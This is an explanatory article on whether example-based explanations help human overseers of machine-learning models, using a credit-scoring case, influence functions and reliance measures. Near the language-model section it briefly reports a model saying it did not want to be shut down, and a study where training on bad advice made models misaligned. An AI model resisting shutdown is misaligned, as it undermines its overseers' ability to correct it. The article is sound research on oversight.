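# Do example-based explanations help human overseers predict and correct model behavior?

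## Overseers, models and the kinds of explanation they are shown

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing other cases, usually from the model's training data. For example, when a bank's model advises against a loan, the loan officer might see two earlier applicants who resemble the current one. The loan officer is an overseer, a person who must judge a model's outputs and can accept, reject or correct them. The main alternative is a feature-based explanation, which scores how much each part of the input (a debt, a word in a text, a patch of an image) contributed to the output. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' outputs intelligible to people. Researchers have proposed using examples to help overseers for more than twenty years, but for much of that time they rarely tested whether overseers did better with them.

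### A loan officer and a model

Lending is a convenient case because a detailed public example exists. AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit of explanation methods from IBM Research, includes a tutorial on 10,459 applications by real homeowners for a line of credit secured on their house. Each record holds 23 facts from the applicant's credit report, such as the age of the oldest account and the share of the credit limit in use. Its label is "Bad" if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments at some point in the 24 months after the account opened, and "Good" otherwise. This is a ground-truth label, meaning that it records the correct answer for the case.

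A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes using a rule learned from examples. Developers start with a general formula that contains many adjustable numbers and give it training data, which are past cases with known labels. An algorithm then gradually changes the numbers so that the formula's outputs match the labels more often. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies lending, says that credit models learn from earlier loans to predict whether a new application will end as a "good loan" or a "bad loan".

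The tutorial's classifier is a small neural network with 262 adjustable numbers. It makes an error when its prediction for an applicant differs from the ground-truth label. To estimate how often this happens, developers test the network on cases kept out of training, and it got 72% of those right. Answering "Bad" every time would be right for 52% of the whole dataset. An officer who always followed the network would therefore be wrong about more than one applicant in four, either lending to someone who falls behind or turning away someone who would have paid.

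For applicant 1272 in the test cases, the network's output is "Bad". Without an explanation, the officer sees only that word and a mixed credit report. The applicant has never been late on any account, but uses 57% of the available revolving credit and had five credit inquiries in the past six months. The applicant's external risk score is 65, compared with an average of 72, and higher is better. The officer can agree or disagree with the network, but nothing on the screen indicates whether it is wrong in this case.

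Feature scores show how much each feature contributed to the model's output. If the model is a simple weighted sum, each feature's score is its weight multiplied by the applicant's value on that feature, measured from the average. The tutorial also fits a model of this kind to the data. Two of its largest weights are +0.65 for the external risk score and −0.55 for the share of revolving credit in use, so a low risk score and heavy borrowing both push the output towards "Bad". A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so LIME, a popular method, makes small changes to the applicant's details, records how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The officer then sees a bar for each feature. The tutorial's weighted-sum model scored slightly better than the network on held-out cases (72.6%), so a bank with only these data would have little reason to use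 the network. Explanations of opaque models matter more for text and images, where simple readable models tend to do worse.

Finally, take away the bars and show two past applications. The tutorial retrieves five for applicant 1272, each with a weight for how well it represents the applicant. These are the two with the largest weights:

| | Applicant 1272 | First past case | Second past case |
|---|---|---|---|
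| External risk score | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 19 | 5 |
| Accounts never late | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Revolving credit in use | 57% | 31% | 232% |
| Inquiries in six months | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Network's prediction | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Weight | – | 0.78 | 0.08 |

The first past applicant had a better risk score than applicant 1272, less revolving debt and no recent inquiries, but the network still predicted "Bad". An officer could take that as support for refusing applicant 1272 or as a sign that the network is too strict.

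The tutorial's code searches only among training cases that the network itself classed as "Bad", and the row named after the repayment outcome actually holds the network's predictions. So the past cases agree with the output for every applicant, whether the output is right or wrong, and the officer never learns whether those borrowers paid. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on the toolkit, also mixes up decisions and outcomes. It shows a loan officer's screen with the heading "Customers similar to Robert and their repayment outcome", but its caption describes applicants who received the same decision. The difference matters because an officer who discovered that the first past applicant had paid on time would have good reason to doubt the network about applicant 1272. For an experiment on decision-making, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition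 on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, displayed both the prediction and the ground-truth label for each of two similar training cases.

### Kinds of example

The word "example" covers several kinds of case, which a developer would find in quite different ways. A nearest neighbour is the training case most similar to the present input by a chosen measure. A prototype is a case that represents a class or part of one, such as a typical borrower who falls behind. ProtoDash, the method used for the table above, falls somewhere between the two because it picks a small set of training cases that together match the applicant. The tutorial argues for this approach on the grounds that an applicant may resemble one earlier refused applicant in having few satisfactory accounts and another in having heavy debts, whereas the five nearest neighbours might all illustrate the same reason.

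An influential example is a training case whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the output. Training data attribution methods look for such cases. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) defines a training case's score as the change in the model's error on the present input when developers retrain the model without that case. Influential cases are not always the ones that most resemble the input. A near-twin of applicant 1272 may have almost no influence, because hundreds of similar records would keep the output the same without it, while an odd record that looks nothing like the applicant might shift the output.

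Counterfactual examples are altered inputs. For applicant 1272, the explanation lowers the credit in use until the output flips to "Good", then presents the altered applicant, who need not be a real person. Surveys disagree about how to classify these examples. *Artificial intelligence explainability*, a review of the technical and ethical issues, lists them among example-based methods. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the IBM toolkit, groups them with feature-based methods because they show the reader which features to change. The second grouping fits better here because an altered applicant has no history or ground-truth label, and so no real outcome to learn from.

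### What an overseer has to do

Overseers need at least four abilities, and gaining one does not guarantee the others. They may have to predict an output before the model produces it, as a loan officer does when advising a customer on whether to apply, or a manager does when deciding which applications the model may handle alone.

An officer also has to decide individual cases, such as whether to accept or overrule the model's output of "Bad" for applicant 1272. The officer could predict every output and still not know which ones are mistaken, because that depends on how borrowers behave.

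To notice that the model is faulty, an overseer has to find a pattern of error or a cause that goes beyond one applicant. Past cases can reveal one. Of the five cases that the tutorial retrieves for applicant 1272, one has a risk score of 0 and lists both its oldest and its newest account as 383 months old. These values look more like missing data that a program has filled in than a real borrower's record. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) gives a clearer example with handwritten digits. A network classified an image of a 6 as a 0, and the image's nearest neighbours were training images that look like 6s but are labelled 0.

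The remaining task is repair, and whoever sees those images also knows how to begin it, by correcting the labels and retraining the network. A loan officer can't do that, so the work goes to developers. When Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning outside academia, model developers emerged as the main audience for training data attribution, more than model users. An organisation may well need several overseers, each with a different task.

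The need to justify a decision to someone else, such as the refused applicant, a manager or a court, is separate from all four. Keane and Kenny draw on earlier work to distinguish transparency, which concerns how a system reached its answer, from justification, which concerns why the answer is a good one. An example can supply either without the other. For instance, if two similar borrowers fell behind on their loans, that is some reason to refuse a third, even if neither record affected the network. Courts have long reasoned from past cases in a stricter way, through precedent, and *Artificial intelligence explainability* gives the comparison with case law as one of the motives for example-based methods.

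Different people will also want different justifications. Arya and colleagues show the loan officer similar past applicants, the refused customer a list of factors they could change, and the bank's executive an overall account of the model. This is a sensible proposal about what each person needs, but it is not a finding. The tutorial also describes the loan officer as gaining "more confidence" in an approval after reading the similar cases. With a network that is wrong more than a quarter of the time, extra confidence helps the bank only if it rises more for correct outputs than for incorrect ones.

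### The legal duty of oversight

European law makes some of these abilities compulsory. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The provider has to put the overseers in a position to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

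- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, and detect and address anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, for which the legal term is automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Most of this corresponds to accepting or overruling outputs and noticing faults. The closest the article comes to repair is "addressing" anomalies. It does not prescribe any kind of explanation, and interpretation tools appear only once, as an example of what an overseer might take into account when reading an output. A bank's supplier could therefore offer feature scores, past cases or perhaps neither.

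The duty covers credit scoring, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists systems that score a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage as high-risk. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems of this type and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installs a credit model in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its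 design may therefore never have to comply with Article 14 for that model.

### Why people expected examples to help

The expectation that example-based explanations help people is older than modern neural networks. In 1982 Roger Schank, who worked on memory and artificial intelligence, proposed that people often deal with a new problem by recalling a similar old one and adapting what worked. This idea grew into case-based reasoning, and engineers built systems that store past cases, retrieve the ones most like the new problem, adapt their solutions and check the result. These systems seemed to need no separate explanation, since the cases they displayed were the cases they had used, and their users were thought to reason in the same way. Keane and Kenny note that supporters claimed a "natural" transparency for these systems because human experts sometimes reason from cases too, and that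 this claim had not always been tested extensively with users.

Neural networks predicted well but did not provide past cases as explanations. Around 1999 two groups proposed combining them with case retrieval. In South Korea, Shin and Park used a network to make the prediction and used what it had learned about the importance of each feature to retrieve similar cases from the same data. In Los Angeles, Caruana and colleagues worked with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They compared patients by the activity each one produced in the network's hidden layer, the numbers it computes between input and output, and offered the closest past patients as the explanation. They reported no trial with doctors. In both designs, unlike in the older systems, the prediction does not depend on the retrieved cases. A separate method selects them afterwards, so they explain the prediction only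 to the extent that this method reflects what the network does.

Cunningham and Nugent (2009) argued in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that simply presenting the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that readers may not see why a case is relevant. One remedy from the same Dublin group was the *a fortiori* case, which lies nearer to the boundary between the two classes than the present input does. The first past applicant in the table is close to being one, with a better risk score and less revolving debt than applicant 1272. If "Bad" was the right answer for that applicant, the case supports "Bad" for applicant 1272 more strongly than an exact twin would. The tutorial's officer does not get the ground-truth label needed to know whether "Bad" was right.

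The Dublin researchers ran user tests, and Keane and Kenny credit them with evidence that the retrieved cases had some explanatory value. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full and found 21 distinct systems that paired a network with case retrieval to provide explanations. But fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested on users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

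## How examples are chosen and whether they reflect the model

A loan officer has time to read two or three past cases, but the training data may contain ten thousand. A developer has to choose how those few are selected, and that choice limits what the officer can learn. Nearest neighbours, prototypes and influential examples can look identical on the officer's screen, even though the case shown may have affected the model's output a great deal or hardly at all.

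### Nearest neighbours inside the network

The simplest way to find similar cases is to compare the inputs directly, but this works badly for images, since two photographs of the same ship may differ in almost every pixel. Developers therefore often compare activations, the lists of numbers in a network's hidden layers, as Caruana and colleagues did with pneumonia patients. In the later layers, two photographs of ships tend to produce similar activations even when their pixels differ greatly.

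In 2020 Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, released ExMatchina, a free tool that works this way. It runs the training cases through the trained network and records each one's activations in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan an input for local patterns. It does the same for the new input, then computes the cosine similarity between the new list, a, and each recorded list, b:

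cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of both lists, so that only their proportions count. For example, (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2) have a similarity of 1, the maximum, because the second list is double the first, while (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) have a similarity of 0. The training cases with the highest similarity become the explanation.

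*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) classes the selection of training examples by cosine similarity as post-hoc because, like the 1999 designs, it chooses the examples after the model makes its prediction. Those examples helped shape the network during training, but cosine similarity does not measure how much.

### Learned prototypes

Some networks make predictions by comparing the input with learned prototypes. In a bird classifier, for example, the early layers turn a photograph into a grid of activation lists, one for each patch of the image. The network also has several prototypes for each species, which are lists of numbers learned during training. To classify a photograph, the network scores how closely each prototype matches the most similar patch, then uses a weighted sum of these scores to get a total for each species. In ProtoPNet, a well-known design from 2019, training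 also replaces each prototype with the activations of the closest patch from a training image of the same species. The user can then see a real picture of, say, the wing that the new wing resembles.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, distinguish prototype-based models from other methods because they provide explanations by design. This is a strong reason to consider their explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its output. In a model that identifies species, for example, changing a prototype's score also changes the total score for the species.

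A prototype network compares image patches by their activations, so it can score two patches as nearly identical when a person sees no resemblance, or sees one the network didn't use. A prototype's role in calculating a prediction also differs from its source photograph's role in training. If a developer removed the photograph and retrained the network, another photograph might supply an almost identical prototype and leave the predictions unchanged. Adding prototypes to an existing model also requires rebuilding and retraining at least part of it.

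### Influence functions

A model with a single adjustable number, θ, is enough to show how far apart similarity and influence can be. The model predicts y = θx, and its training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 30). Least squares chooses the θ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this model the answer is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

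θ = (1 + 4 + 300) / (1 + 4 + 100) = 305 / 105 ≈ 2.90

At x = 1.5 the model predicts about 4.36. The table gives the result of removing each point and fitting the model again.

| Point removed | Distance from x = 1.5 | New θ | New prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2.92 | 4.38 | +0.03 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 2.98 | 4.47 | +0.11 |
| (10, 30) | 8.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −2.86 |

The high prediction comes almost entirely from the distant point, while the two nearest neighbours lower it slightly.

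Refitting takes no time with three points, but nobody can retrain a large network once for every training case. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They calculate how the trained model would respond if one training case counted very slightly more:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training case and t is the case to explain, each with its input and label.
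- θ now stands for all the adjustable numbers in the trained model.
- L is the loss, which measures the model's error on a case.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss on z changes as each adjustable number changes. It is the push that z exerts on the model, and it is zero if the model could not fit z any better.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the numbers move. H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves sharply, the other training cases hold the model in place and a push from z moves it little.
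- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes out as one number.

Read from right to left, the formula takes the push from z, converts it into a change in the model's parameters, and converts that into a change in the error on t. A positive result means that giving z more weight would increase the error on t. To estimate the effect of removing z, Koh and Liang multiply the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training cases.

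The regression can be used to check the formula. The formula estimates changes in the prediction instead of the error if ∇L(t, θ) is replaced with the gradient of the prediction, which is 1.5, and the transpose is dropped. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 105/3 = 35. The model's error on (10, 30) is about 0.95, so its push is 9.5, and the formula estimates that removing it changes the prediction by −0.14. For (2, 2) the estimate is +0.11, which is correct to two decimal places. The formula still ranks (10, 30) first but understates its effect 21-fold, because H is computed from all three points. The distant point contributes 100 of the 105 in the sum of squares, so removing it leaves θ only weakly constrained.

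In real networks, too, the most influential training examples may not resemble the case being explained. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish. For one, a neural network, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) explains that training on contrasting examples can also reduce the error on a case.

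When examples are chosen by influence, those the model fits badly can appear in explanations where they seem out of place, because they affect the model strongly. *RelatIF* (2020) illustrates this with a classifier that guesses a surname's language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the most influential training examples were names like Tokovoi and Bakai, all Russian names that the classifier mistook for Japanese. A modified score, relative influence, discounts examples with a large effect on the model in general, and it returned Gasyukov and Tsayukov instead. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the top example by plain influence belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time on average, compared with 78% for relative influence and 89% for cosine similarity in the last hidden layer.

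### Cases for and against an output

Any of these methods can return a one-sided set of examples. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a text message about a "secret admirer" that a classifier correctly marks as spam. The four most influential training messages are near-copies of it, all labeled "spam". They show a user that similar messages were spam, but not how the classifier separates them from ordinary ones.

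AIDE is a contrastive method, which means that it also shows cases from the other side. It sorts influential cases by the direction in which they push the model and by whether their labels match its output:

| | Same label as the output | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards the output | Support | Support by contrast |
| Pushes away from the output | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

For the spam message, the "support" examples include an advertisement for a dating service. The "support by contrast" examples include an ordinary message that differs from the spam, "i have a date on sunday with will".

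To fill each group, AIDE first keeps only the cases with extreme influence. It then picks cases one at a time to maximise a weighted total of influence (0.2), closeness to the input (0.8) and variety among the chosen cases (0.5). The heavy weight on closeness keeps out most of the unusual cases that selecting by influence alone returns, but still lets one in when the input is unusual in the same way.

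The groups AIDE shows depend on the user's purpose. It shows the two supporting groups if the output seems correct, all four groups if it seems wrong, and the support and oppose groups if it is ambiguous. This is awkward for an overseer, who is often trying to find out whether the output is correct. A loan officer who wrongly trusted the output of "Bad" for applicant 1272 would see only cases that support it. Using the ambiguous setting for every applicant would be safer, because the officer would then see borrowers who fell behind and pushed the model towards "Bad" next to borrowers who repaid and pushed it towards "Good".

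### Checking the examples against the model

Hanawa and colleagues first applied a minimal test of faithfulness. For each method, they ranked the training cases for each input twice, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights were random. If the two rankings agree closely, the method is not explaining the trained network. Cosine similarity between raw inputs fails because it doesn't use the network. Influence functions and cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed, but cosine similarity across all the hidden layers together failed. They did not test ExMatchina's choice of layer, so a developer who uses ExMatchina should run the test.

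A method can pass this test and still pick cases that had little to do with the output. Judging whether the examples make sense doesn't help either. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared methods for tracing a generated image to its training images. For a picture of a skateboarder, every method ranked skateboarding scenes highest, including methods that compared images by appearance alone, without using the generator.

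The direct test of an influence estimate is to remove the training example, retrain the model and measure what changes. Koh and Liang did this with a handwritten digit that the model had misclassified. They removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, one at a time, and retrained after each removal. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets the formula's assumptions, the estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. However, they continued training this network from its existing state instead of retraining from scratch, which makes agreement easier to achieve.

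*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, notes that influence functions for neural networks in general approximate the proximal Bregman response. Roughly, this is how a trained model would change if developers adjusted it to fit one training example better or worse, while penalising large departures from its current outputs and parameters. Influence functions do not estimate the result of retraining the model from scratch without that example. An overseer who reads that an example "influenced the output" will probably take it to mean that the output would have been different without the example, which is a stronger claim.

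### Influence in language models

Until 2023, researchers had used influence functions only on models with at most hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, because H has a row and a column for each. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes more efficient approximations that extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion. In one test, researchers looked for the training passages that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a version with 810 million adjustable numbers, these passages shared phrases with the statement, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest version, they dealt with related themes, such as survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions.

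Anthropic also found that a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, but any single passage contributed very little. An explanation that shows three passages, even the three most influential, may therefore leave out thousands of others that the output depends on.

Retraining models of that size for each check would take too much compute, so researchers have tested the method on much smaller ones. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) instead trained models on invented facts, so that the only possible sources were the documents that stated them.

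Methods that ignore the model sometimes do surprisingly well. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it write sentences. For each sentence, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked training passage and measured how far the sentence's probability moved. It moved by an average of 159% when they chose passages by word overlap, 4% with TrackStar (a gradient-based method), and 2% with random passages. This test favours word overlap, since extra training on the same words is bound to affect their probability. They also retrained a second model, built on literary texts, without the top-ranked passages. Removing the passages chosen by their own gradient-based method did more damage than removing those chosen by word overlap.

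Influence functions look weakest when researchers use the scores to change the training data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four language models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They scored every instruction-response pair used in fine-tuning, a late stage of training. They then selected the 2.5% of examples that, according to the scores, should most strengthen or weaken this behaviour, and retrained the models with those examples either deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and erratic, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Larger or smaller changes in weight did not produce a consistent pattern either.

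They found much the same for refusal of harmful requests. On one benchmark, a model's score fell from 0.792 to 0.784 after they deleted the examples ranked as most helpful to refusal. Deleting random examples lowered it more, to 0.763. Although deleting the selected examples had little effect, they were connected with the behavior, because rewriting their responses changed it far more than rewriting those in random examples.

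*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, in which developers removed the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output and toxicity fell by at most 10%. One likely cause is redundancy, as with the near-twins of applicant 1272. For this reason, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* warns that influence functions may miss the effect of a whole group of sentences, and its researchers checked their method by training 270 models with different groups removed. There is also positive evidence from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), in which models trained on the more influential parts of a dataset of bad advice became misaligned more often.

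### When methods disagree

Two developers who explain the same output with different attribution methods will often show different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, activations, similarity scores from a separate text model, or word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word-overlap methods and those based on a separate text model. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick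 whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that many of the methods estimate different quantities, so disagreement between them doesn't show that most are wrong. The quantity depends on which behavior the developer tracks, how the training case is changed (by removing it, say, or giving it slightly more weight), and whether the model then takes a single training step or settles fully into a new best fit. Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could calculate exact answers. The exact ranking of training cases for a single training step had almost no correlation with the exact ranking for a full adjustment to a tiny change in weight.

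The regression behaves in the same way. Giving very slightly more weight to (10, 30) moves the prediction only about 1.25 times as far as doing the same to (2, 2). Removing (10, 30) moves it 25 times as far as removing (2, 2). Both results are correct, so an explanation based on "influential" cases is incomplete unless the developer specifies which change they meant. There is also approximation error, which Li and colleagues found grows with the size of the change.

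### Helpful examples that had no part in the output

An example can justify a decision without having affected the model, as with the two earlier borrowers who fell behind. Suppose an overseer of the regression sees the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). These are a good reason to expect a value near 1.5 at x = 1.5 and reject the model's prediction of 4.36. The overseer may well be right to overrule the model, but still doesn't know why the prediction was so high. The point (10, 30) explains it, but would look irrelevant if shown alone.

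Better decisions in a user study do not prove that the examples reflect the model, because participants might do equally well with similar cases retrieved from the same records without using the model. Researchers can test this by giving one group such cases. Asking people which explanation they prefer, as Jeyakumar and colleagues did, is even less informative about whether the examples reflect the model, since an unfaithful example can be just as appealing as a faithful one.

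How faithful the examples must be to the model depends on the task. A bank that only wants its officers to catch more bad outputs can use any examples that help them do so. A developer who wants to find the training record behind an error needs faithful examples, because a convincingly similar record that did not influence the output would lead them to correct the wrong one.

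## What counts as helping an overseer

Each of an overseer's abilities needs its own measure. The choice of measure can determine whether the same explanation looks useful or harmful.

### Predicting the output

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it in two ways. One was forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Participants first studied 16 cases with the ground-truth labels and the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases without looking back. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and predicted outputs for the same new cases again. The score is the change in accuracy between the two rounds. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar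 two-phase test, with both people and language models making the predictions.

In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model would do if the input changed. For example, the network classed applicant 1272, who was using 57% of their available revolving credit, as "Bad", and the person predicts whether it would still do so at 20%. A loan officer needs this skill to advise a refused customer on what to change before reapplying.

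In both tests, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is wrong, so a high score is no evidence that the participant would have overruled the model.

### Answering before and after the advice

Most researchers measure reliance with the judge-advisor system, a design borrowed from the study of human advice. A person (the judge) answers a case alone, sees the output of the model (the advisor), and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found a multi-step design of this kind in 20. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with a correct output learned from it or already knew the answer.

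Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios on this design, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

- CAᵢ is 1 if the person's first answer to case i was wrong and the model was right, and 0 otherwise.
- CAIRᵢ is 1 if, in such a case, the person's final answer was right.
- IAᵢ is 1 if the person's first answer was right and the model was wrong.
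- CSRᵢ is 1 if, in such a case, the person kept the right answer.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. They leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, since an unchanged answer there doesn't show whether the person relied on the model.

Neither ratio means much alone, because a person who always follows the model has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never follows it has the reverse. When there are only two possible answers, someone who adopts the model's answer in a random 30% of disagreements will average a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. The two ratios therefore add up to about 1 for a person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and to more than 1 for a person who adopts the model's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

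Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants gave way to the model in 30% of the cases where it was right (a RAIR of 0.30) and 28% of the cases where it was wrong (an RSR of 0.72, since they kept their own answer in the other 72%). They therefore hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Another group also saw the influential words highlighted, a feature-based explanation, and gave way in 31% of the cases where the model was wrong and 39% where it was right.

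The most demanding standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone:

accuracy together > max(accuracy of person, accuracy of model)

Participants who saw the highlighted words did not reach it. They got 56% right, not significantly better than the 54% they got alone. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the model's errors are random, a person can do no better than follow either the model or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate. The person and the model together can do better only if the errors have a pattern that the person can recognise.

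### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications using a model that is right in 60 and wrong in 40. The officer's first answer is wrong in 30 of the 60 cases the model gets right, and right in 25 of the 40 it gets wrong. Each application has two possible answers, and the officer never changes an answer that matches the model's. The table compares the results without an explanation and with examples.

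| First answer | Model | Final answer | No explanation | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 20 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 8 |
| Right | Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |
| **Total right at the end** | | | **65** | **65** |

Without an explanation, RAIR is 15/30 = 0.50 and RSR is 20/25 = 0.80. With examples, RAIR rises to 18/30 = 0.60 and RSR falls to 17/25 = 0.68. Accuracy is the same in both conditions and higher than the officer alone (55 right) or the model alone (60 right) would achieve, so both show complementary performance. A researcher who reported only accuracy would miss that, with examples, the officer defers to the model in 26 of the 55 disagreements instead of 20, and is no better at choosing which ones.

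The two changes cancel out only because the model is right 60% of the time. If the officer's rates stayed the same, the examples would raise final accuracy by 3.75 percentage points with a model that was right 90% of the time, and lower it by 1.25 points with one that was right 50% of the time. The costs of the two kinds of mistake may also differ, since an unpaid loan can cost a bank far more than a lost customer.

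Something similar happens in real studies. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher with examples than with feature-based explanations, but RSR was lower than with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

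The judge-advisor design may itself improve how people rely on the model. Green and Chen found earlier that people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. A bank that shows officers the model's output from the start should expect worse results than a judge-advisor study reports.

### Noticing and repairing faults

RAIR and RSR concern errors in single cases. To test whether people notice that a model is faulty, researchers need models they already know to be faulty or sound. A faulty model might rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Participants study a model's outputs and explanations, then decide whether it is fit for use.

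A test of whether people can spot a faulty model should also include a sound one. If 16 of 20 people reject the faulty model but 14 of 20 also reject the sound one, most of the rejections reflect suspicion of any model. In a stricter test, people must also name the fault, because a developer can do little if told only that something is wrong.

Researchers measure repair by comparing the model's accuracy, or another property such as fairness, before and after the person's corrections, on cases not used for training or repair.

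### Conditions for a fair comparison

Any of these scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation, most obviously because people see the model's advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. People without AI got 46% right, those with an AI's recommendations 68%, and those with recommendations and explanations 74%. The recommendations added 22 points and the explanations 6. Without the group that saw only recommendations, the researchers might have credited the explanations with all 28 points.

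Tests of simulatability also need to keep the explained cases separate from the test cases, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. For example, LIME's display may include the predicted probability. The past applicants shown in the IBM tutorial would also reveal the output, because they always share the new applicant's predicted class. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that explained and tested the same items. Reliance studies don't have this problem, because participants see the output anyway.

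Studies should show participants equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who knows the subject can ignore the explanations, give the true answer every time and still predict 90% of its outputs. In a balanced test, this strategy scores 50%. Reliance studies also need plenty of wrong outputs, or RSR will be calculated from only a few cases. Schemmer and colleagues showed each participant eight right outputs and eight wrong ones, although their model was 86% accurate overall. But a change in accuracy on such a sample may not carry over to normal use, as the officer's results with the 50% and 90% models illustrate. RAIR and RSR carry over better, provided people behave the same way when errors are rarer.

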